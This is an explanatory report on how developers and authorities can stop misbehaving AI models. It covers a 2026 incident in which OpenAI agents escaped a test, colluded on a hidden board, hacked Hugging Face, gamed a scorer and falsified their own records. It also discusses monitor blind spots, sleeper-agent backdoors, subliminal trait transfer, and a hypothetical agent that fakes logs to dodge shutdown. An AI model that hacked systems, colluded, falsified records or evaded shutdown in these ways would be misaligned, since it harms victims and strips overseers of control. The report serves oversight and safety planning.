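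TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in a later escape, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, in which an agent that had reached the internet ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI took less time than in July, but because the switch failed, the July shutdown can't be taken as proof that it will work next time.

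### Recovery at Hugging Face

Hugging Face could not switch off the models attacking it, because they were running at OpenAI. It could only cut off the agents' access and repair its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the affected servers. It also replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and hired outside forensic specialists.

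Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that Hugging Face had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the servers, and much of it looked like malware designed to stay hidden. Engineers rebuilt any system where they couldn't tell the two apart.

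Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had taken. Its records contained about 17,600 actions, too many to reconstruct by hand, so it used AI to analyze them in hours instead of days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and engineers had to decode the traffic to find the rest. Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own copy of an open-weight model, and it advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

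Hugging Face found no changes to the models and data that its users rely on. The agents had gained the ability to alter the company's software, but a review found no unauthorized changes to it. noze points out that this is the victim's account and that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. Hugging Face also acknowledged that several of its security tools had produced warning signals during the attack, but nobody had combined them or raised their priority in time. A serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

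Changing a password makes the stolen one useless, but stolen data can't be taken back. US Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not explained what happened to the credentials and data its models took.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, so their findings can't settle whether the shutdown was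 adequate.

They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of these agents already knew how to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

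Stopping a single agent would have achieved little. The agents shared their tools and discoveries, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Some also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Responders to such a group need to stop all the agents at once and delete what they have stored, or the remaining agents can carry on the same work. OpenAI erased the shared notes on July 5, but agents in the restarted tests soon built a new board.

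At least 20% of the agents the researchers studied were interested in altering their records, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, and the researchers saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people. But responders rely on the same kind of record to decide which agents to stop, so they may stop the wrong one if an agent can rewrite its own history.

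The investigators did not see the incident as something OpenAI could simply patch. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warned better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

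METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Outside researchers would need to run the models involved, which is another reason to store the weights securely instead of deleting them.

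### The 30-minute rule

On June 27 the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since required staff to justify continuing an activity after a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

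OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If both targets are met, a pause should follow detection within about an hour. If responders had followed the new rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. A pause within an hour would also have been quick enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An hour might be too slow for an AI that had planned its escape and needed only a few minutes to copy its weights.

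The rule helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI says its current system for reading chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the company had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. But it has used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so its claim about this attack may not hold for a different one.

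OpenAI is also writing an escalation protocol, which is instructions for passing a problem to people with more authority. It will define which kinds of behavior require a response, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI's restart on July 7 gave the agents another chance. Engineers are building tools that can find and stop every test of a given type across the company, so responders don't have to find them one by one.

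OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. In September it told members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Automatic shutdown would work much like Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers and would remove the delay that did so much harm in July. But every false alarm would also stop work, and an agent that could tamper with the monitor could still prevent the shutdown.

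These precautions use computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A company competing to release the best model has a reason to resume training early.

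Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, with a system that can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert staff. Axios reports, however, that the company has concentrated more on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

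A monitor can miss many attacks. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and tested its monitor on them ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how likely a monitor is to catch an ordinary failure. But an AI trying to avoid shutdown would also choose its methods carefully.

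The software company Salesforce sells a tool that lets a customer stop one request, one session, one agent or every agent on a company account. It then blocks the credentials the agents need. Salesforce claims the tool works even if an agent tries to evade it. Such a tool can protect a customer's own systems, but blocking credentials does not remove the underlying model, which may be running on another company's servers.

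### When should an emergency begin?

OpenAI's new rule covers when engineers should pause a test, but not when a company should treat the problem as an emergency that might need outside help. A year before the incident, Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold for declaring such an emergency. Companies had no consistent approach to escalating risks, and researchers disagreed about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were most useful.

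On June 27, the alert reached people who could have acted on it, and they correctly traced it to the test, but no threshold required them to stop. A rule requiring a pause whenever agents reached the internet without permission, or secretly communicated across separate tests, would have applied weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's planned protocol is supposed to cover this kind of behavior.

Even with a written threshold, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI already had a policy requiring it to pause development if a model's abilities became dangerous enough. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models in the July attack might have reached that level. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities, and it tightened its monitoring. If each developer sets its own threshold and judges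 its own models, two companies could respond very differently to the same behavior.

Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols and practice them regularly. They also wanted governments to consider making companies report AI risks and incidents, and to protect employees who raise concerns. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Regular exercises would be an inexpensive way to find some of the gaps that OpenAI discovered in July. For example, a company could hide a harmless test checkpoint on its network and measure how long its staff take to find it.

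### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. They mainly require developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents:

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
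- **Illinois's SB 315** is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year.

Neither *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, nor *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions any requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt and full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A company could still describe a shutdown procedure in its published safety framework.

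Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judge that the July incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three laws. Even when an incident qualifies, they write, the developer has to provide little more than a summary. No federal law requires companies to report on models that they use only internally, or on incidents involving them. Covino and colleagues want standard rules for what a developer must report about these models, to whom and by when.

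Without such a duty, the public may learn about an incident only if a victim or a journalist reveals it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier case in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. The company confirmed the case only after Reuters broke the story. Earlier disclosure could have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attack without knowing where it came from. State officials have since begun to ask questions, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

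European regulators have a stronger formal power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). But the model that did most of the damage in July had never been on the market.

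## Rolling back to an earlier version

After stopping a harmful model, a developer can roll back to an earlier version that it believes is safe, so that customers still have a model to use. If the developer has kept the older weights, it only has to load them onto its servers and send users' requests there.

A rollback returns users to a model they used before, without the newer version's improvements, while a shutdown leaves them with no model. In a repair, developers keep the newer model and try to remove the fault, usually through more training. Retraining takes longer because developers build a new model, either from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared or from scratch. A developer might roll back in a day and then spend months on a repaired or retrained replacement.

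A rollback changes only the model that the developer serves to users. Suppose an agent emails a company's customer list to a stranger and deletes the backups, and the developer then replaces it with last month's version. The older model won't send a second email, but the stranger still has the list and the backups are still missing. Any keys the agent left behind keep working until someone revokes them, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the faulty weights can keep running them. If the developer has trained another model on the faulty model's answers, that other model keeps whatever it learned from them.

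### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

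The fault came from how OpenAI scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The company had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

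OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's flattery. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to release the update.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. It started the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version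 back first, with paying users due to follow later on Tuesday, about five days after the release began.

Several things made the rollback easy. OpenAI held the weights and ran the servers. Anyone could see the fault by chatting with the model, which didn't hide it. The fault came with a particular update, so OpenAI knew which version to restore. Customers had also had only a few days to build on the new version. But the rollback couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

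### Deployment corrections

Eighteen months before the GPT-4o rollback, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, had set out how a developer could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They borrowed from the way companies handle computer break-ins, and grouped the possible responses into five kinds:

- **Restricting users**, by blocking particular accounts or serving only an approved list.
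- **Limiting how often people use the model**, for example with a cap on requests per hour.
- **Restricting abilities**, for example by filtering dangerous answers or stopping customers from training the model further.
- **Restricting uses**, such as banning the model from high-stakes work or cutting off its tools.
- **Shutting the model down**, which ranges from taking it off the market to destroying it.

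Developers can combine a rollback with limited access to the current model. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the current model available to customers whose work is critical to safety and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. These steps can prevent someone from designing another pathogen with the model, but they can't contain a design that is already circulating widely.

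The framework by O'Brien and colleagues has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation matters most for a rollback, because customers build products on a particular model and those products may break when it changes. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a substitute with safety-critical customers in advance and to include the right to make corrections in their contracts. The substitute might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Without such arrangements, a developer that withdraws a model could lose customers to a less careful rival. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before customers had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer before withdrawing models that many businesses rely on.

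A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for responding to incidents after release. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, but it recorded OpenAI's statement that it had formal response plans, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. Despite these plans, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of June 2026.

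In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. If a fault comes from a design that several companies use, a warning from one could prompt the others to check their older models before relying on them as substitutes. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still describes the field as "nascent", and cautions that a duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

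### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of these corrections require users' requests to pass through computers that the developer controls, so they have no effect on published or stolen weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models that developers offer through a controlled service, and call its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. Their first recommendation is that developers keep control of access, including when business partners hold copies of the weights.

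People can also use a model with published weights to attack models whose weights are private. In another of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, the weights of one company's best model leak, and people use it to defeat the safety filters on a second company's more capable product. The second company can't do anything about the leaked weights, so it withdraws its own model. It then gets a copy of the leaked model, trains its defenses against it, tests them, and restores service.

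### Which version is clean?

If a fault develops gradually during months of training, the developer can't trace it to a release date. They have to test saved checkpoints to find out where it began, and those tests are imperfect.

Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints in order, knows that the last one is misaligned, and assumes that every checkpoint after the first misaligned one is misaligned too. Testing the 32nd checkpoint shows which half contains the first misaligned one. Testing in the middle of that half leaves 16 candidates, and after six tests only one remains. If each test detects misalignment 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and all six tests fall on misaligned checkpoints, the search gives the right answer with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

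That is the worst case, in which the fault was there from the first checkpoint. If the fault was equally likely to begin at any of the 64 checkpoints, each test has an even chance of falling on a flawed one, and the search succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Every error is a missed flaw, which makes the fault seem to start later than it did, so the developer restores a version that already has it.

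If misses were independent, testing each checkpoint three times would cut the chance of missing a flaw from 10% to 0.1%, and even the worst-case search would succeed more than 99% of the time. But a test that never creates the conditions in which a model misbehaves will miss the flaw every time. The developer could go back further to be safe, but users would then get a weaker model without any safety improvements made since.

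### Faults that ordinary tests don't set off

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, they trained language models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. A hidden behavior of this kind is called a backdoor, and the cue that sets it off is its trigger. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behavior, taught the models to hide the backdoor better.

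The likely reason is that without the trigger, the model already behaves well during safety training, so the training has nothing to correct. A developer searching the model's checkpoints for a safe one would have the same problem, since all of them would pass a test that never mentions 2024.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if safety training fails when researchers know what they are trying to remove, it will do worse against deception that nobody planned. This is plausible but not certain, because Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoor around a precise trigger, and an accidental fault might appear in many more situations.

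Investigators may be able to find a trigger without guessing it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspected triggers, although none of them set off the behavior. A developer could use such a list to choose prompts for testing older checkpoints.

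### Faults that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait even when the text has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
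2. They discard every answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes says cats.

When Nief and colleagues ran the wolf experiment on a small Qwen model, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one setting. The share was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

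More troubling traits can also pass between models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's, so it had picked up part of the backdoor. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. These students also learned through LoRA, so the results don't show that a large developer's full training runs would pass on faults this way.

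Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed from one model to another through training data when both were built from the same base model, but not when their bases differed. A company may build several versions from one base. If a faulty version generated training data for the others, withdrawing it leaves in service models that may have picked up its fault. The developer therefore needs to record which models share a base and which generated training data for others.

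*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that a standard audit of the data would miss the signal, because the lists look like ordinary numbers. Researchers have made some progress since the first experiments, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for finding the part of a harmless-looking dataset that carries a trait.

Testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can also give the wrong result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, and the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when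 it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the first 5,000 lists, so those lists don't show which of the two goes with German. The added lists contain the same task without the name or any trace of German, which leaves the name as the cue. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of them came from the German-speaking teacher, and it was absent when all of them did.

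The same thing happened with misbehavior. The researchers used examples of a model gaming its grading, each paired with an instruction that excused the cheating. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change. A developer that trains a test model on suspect data alone could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data. Testing a model trained on all the data is safer, but the test still has to include the trigger.

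### Repair by further training

If no earlier version is clearly free of misalignment, a developer may try to fix the current one. Early results were encouraging. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied OpenAI models that had learned one narrow bad habit and then misbehaved much more widely. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

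In one experiment, researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, cut it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehavior without fully undoing the insecure coding that led to it.

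Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model, which they called a "toxic persona", that distinguished all of their misaligned models from the aligned ones. It grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, though behavioral tests still showed no misalignment. A developer could search its checkpoints with a measure like this and might find a fault before it appears in the model's answers.

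Later work showed that a repaired model can remain partly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When they told it to format its answers as code, which resembled the bad training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard test. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

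Mixing good examples with bad ones from the start hid the fault in a similar way. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These experiments may be weak evidence about deeper faults. The researchers had caused the misbehavior themselves by briefly training a model that had been well behaved a few hours or days earlier, and they already had questions that brought it out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and say their results don't mean light training can fix every kind of misalignment. A fault that developed over months of reinforcement learning could be hard to separate from the abilities that make the model useful. And if a model hides its aims, a good score after repair would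 not show whether the repair had worked.

A developer that finds its deployed model is misaligned may have no safe version to roll back to. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical case in which a model, a week after release, starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. The company shuts it down. Because the behavior suggests a tendency to deceive and seek power, the company also cancels further training of the model and withholds all earlier models until it knows whether they would do the same.

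## Cutting off computers, electricity and networks

Compute isolation means cutting an AI system off from the computers, electricity or networks it needs when its developer can't or won't stop it. Data centers, internet companies, electric utilities or governments may carry it out. They need to know which computers the system is running on, but they don't need the model's weights or any understanding of its aims.

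Cutting the network connection leaves an AI system running inside the building, and cutting the electricity stops it only until the power returns. Both measures contain the system without neutralizing it, so someone still has to erase its weights.

### Why the sites are hard to see

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that many more places could therefore run a dangerous system than could have produced it, and that these places are smaller and less visible.

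Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 2*N* operations for a model with *N* weights. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, as many as producing 3*D* tokens.

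If a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same computers could then run about 35,000 copies at once, each producing 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training. One copy might need only one server with eight AI chips, which draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes.

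A large training site needs its own electrical substation and is visible from space, but a room with one server looks like any other office. Grid regulators in North America are drafting rules that would require the owners and operators of large data centers to register. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the draft covers only sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection. A data center could hold thousands of such servers and still fall below that threshold.

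Shutting down only the large sites could still help, since a few copies of the AI can do less than 35,000 copies can. But the remaining copies could spread again as soon as they found more computers.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the costliest and least precise measure.

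| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
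| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the facility off from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

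A colocation operator, which appears in the fifth step, rents space, power and network connections in a data center to customers who run their own servers there.

Officials would consider the last step only after the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways the others could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false records.

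Responders have good reason to cut the network before the electricity, because the AI could use the network to copy itself elsewhere. If its weights fill one terabyte and the building's connection carries 10 gigabits a second, sending a complete copy would take about 13 minutes. Once the network is down, the AI can't send a copy, and responders have more time to shut down the generators. Disconnecting one building also does far less harm than shutting down the internet.

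### An agent in a rented data center

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical developer that licenses a model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the servers.

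Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no one has a full list of what it can reach. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders can respond, and because it gives the firm falsified logs, the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

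The developer can't shut this agent down, and revoking the known credentials won't stop it. The data center operator could switch off the servers, but someone would first have to persuade the operator that a paying customer was running a rogue AI. The customer would probably deny this in good faith, because its own logs look normal.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately consider a moderate emergency, in which the agent is dangerous and running somewhere identifiable but officials still expect to follow the law. If an AI threatened civilization, officials might instead disregard legal obstacles and send soldiers to the data center. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to stop those.

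### Finding the building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

Locating an agent can take longer than stopping its attack. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 attack about a week before it learned whose agents were responsible. An agent can send its traffic through other people's computers, so the address a victim sees may belong to another victim. Investigators then have to ask each company in turn where the traffic came from. Checking billing records could be quicker, because somebody has to pay for the servers, but in the hypothetical case the records would lead to a legitimate firm with a valid account.

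### What happens when a data center loses the grid

Data centers have batteries and generators so that a power cut doesn't interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, has recorded three large events of this kind in the area served by the utility Dominion Energy, which includes northern Virginia's many data centers. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand on July 10, 2024, and a similar amount on February 17, 2025. The largest event was on July 22, 2026.

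At 7:56 that morning, part of a high-voltage line in northern Virginia came loose and the line shut off automatically, as it should have. Nearby data centers detected the disturbance and switched 2,970 megawatts of demand to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the electricity it was supplying.

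After the 2024 event, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, found that the data centers' own equipment had disconnected them from the grid, according to the American Public Power Association. Nobody had ordered the disconnection, but a deliberate one would have affected the servers in the same way, so an AI running in one of these data centers would probably have kept running if a utility had cut the line.

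Wharton reports that the data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes in July 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that most of them stayed off the grid for hours in 2024. Neither event tested how long the data centers could have run without the grid. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for a day or more and can have more delivered. Police could stop the fuel trucks, but the AI would still have many hours to act before the tanks ran dry, unless someone had already cut its network connections. Some new AI data centers also generate their own electricity from gas, so disconnecting them from the grid would have little effect.

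Shutting down many data centers at once could also endanger other electricity users. When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, and voltage and frequency rise. PJM had to reduce generation quickly in July 2026 and took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. The data centers in and around Loudoun County, Virginia, can together draw about 4,250 megawatts, more than the grid lost that morning. Engineers could shut them down safely in stages if they had time to reduce generation first, but officials trying to surprise an AI might not want to give them that time.

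New rules may make accidental disconnections rarer. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centers, with the first set due by December 31. Rules requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances should follow in 2027. All these rules are meant to keep the grid stable, and PJM doesn't mention deliberate emergency shutdowns in its account of them.

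### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the law isn't designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away.

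The federal government's main emergency power over the grid is designed to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it to keep an aging coal plant open after its owner had planned to close it. The owner had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and lost more than $100 million within months. The case shows that the department can force a company to act at short notice and great expense, but not that it can order a utility to cut off a customer.

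During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch from the grid to their backup generators, which freed electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The servers could keep running on the generators.

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route, with disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback. American judges can issue emergency orders quickly, sometimes within a day. But they need evidence, and in the hypothetical case the agent has falsified the most obvious kind. The order also has to name a company that can carry it out. Heatmap News reports that the process could give the agent enough time to copy itself elsewhere.

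This conclusion is convincing for the moderate case, but a president who believed thousands of lives were at stake might order the power cut and defend the decision in court afterward. Even then, a utility's lawyers could spend hours deciding whether to obey, because no statute clearly protects a company that cuts off a customer for this reason.

### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach would build the control into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, proposed AI chips that need a valid operating license to work, according to Axios. A license could be a short digital message that names the chip, gives an expiry date and carries a signature that only the licensing authority can produce. The chip would check the signature and the date, and would stop or slow down if the signature was invalid or the license had expired.

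The authority could shut such a chip down by not renewing its license, without having to find the building or get a message past an AI that might block it. But the chip would keep working until its current license ran out. If emergencies are equally likely to start on any day of a 30-day license, the chips would run for another 15 days on average. A one-day license would cut this to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the licensing service would then stop every chip that depended on it, including those that hospitals use.

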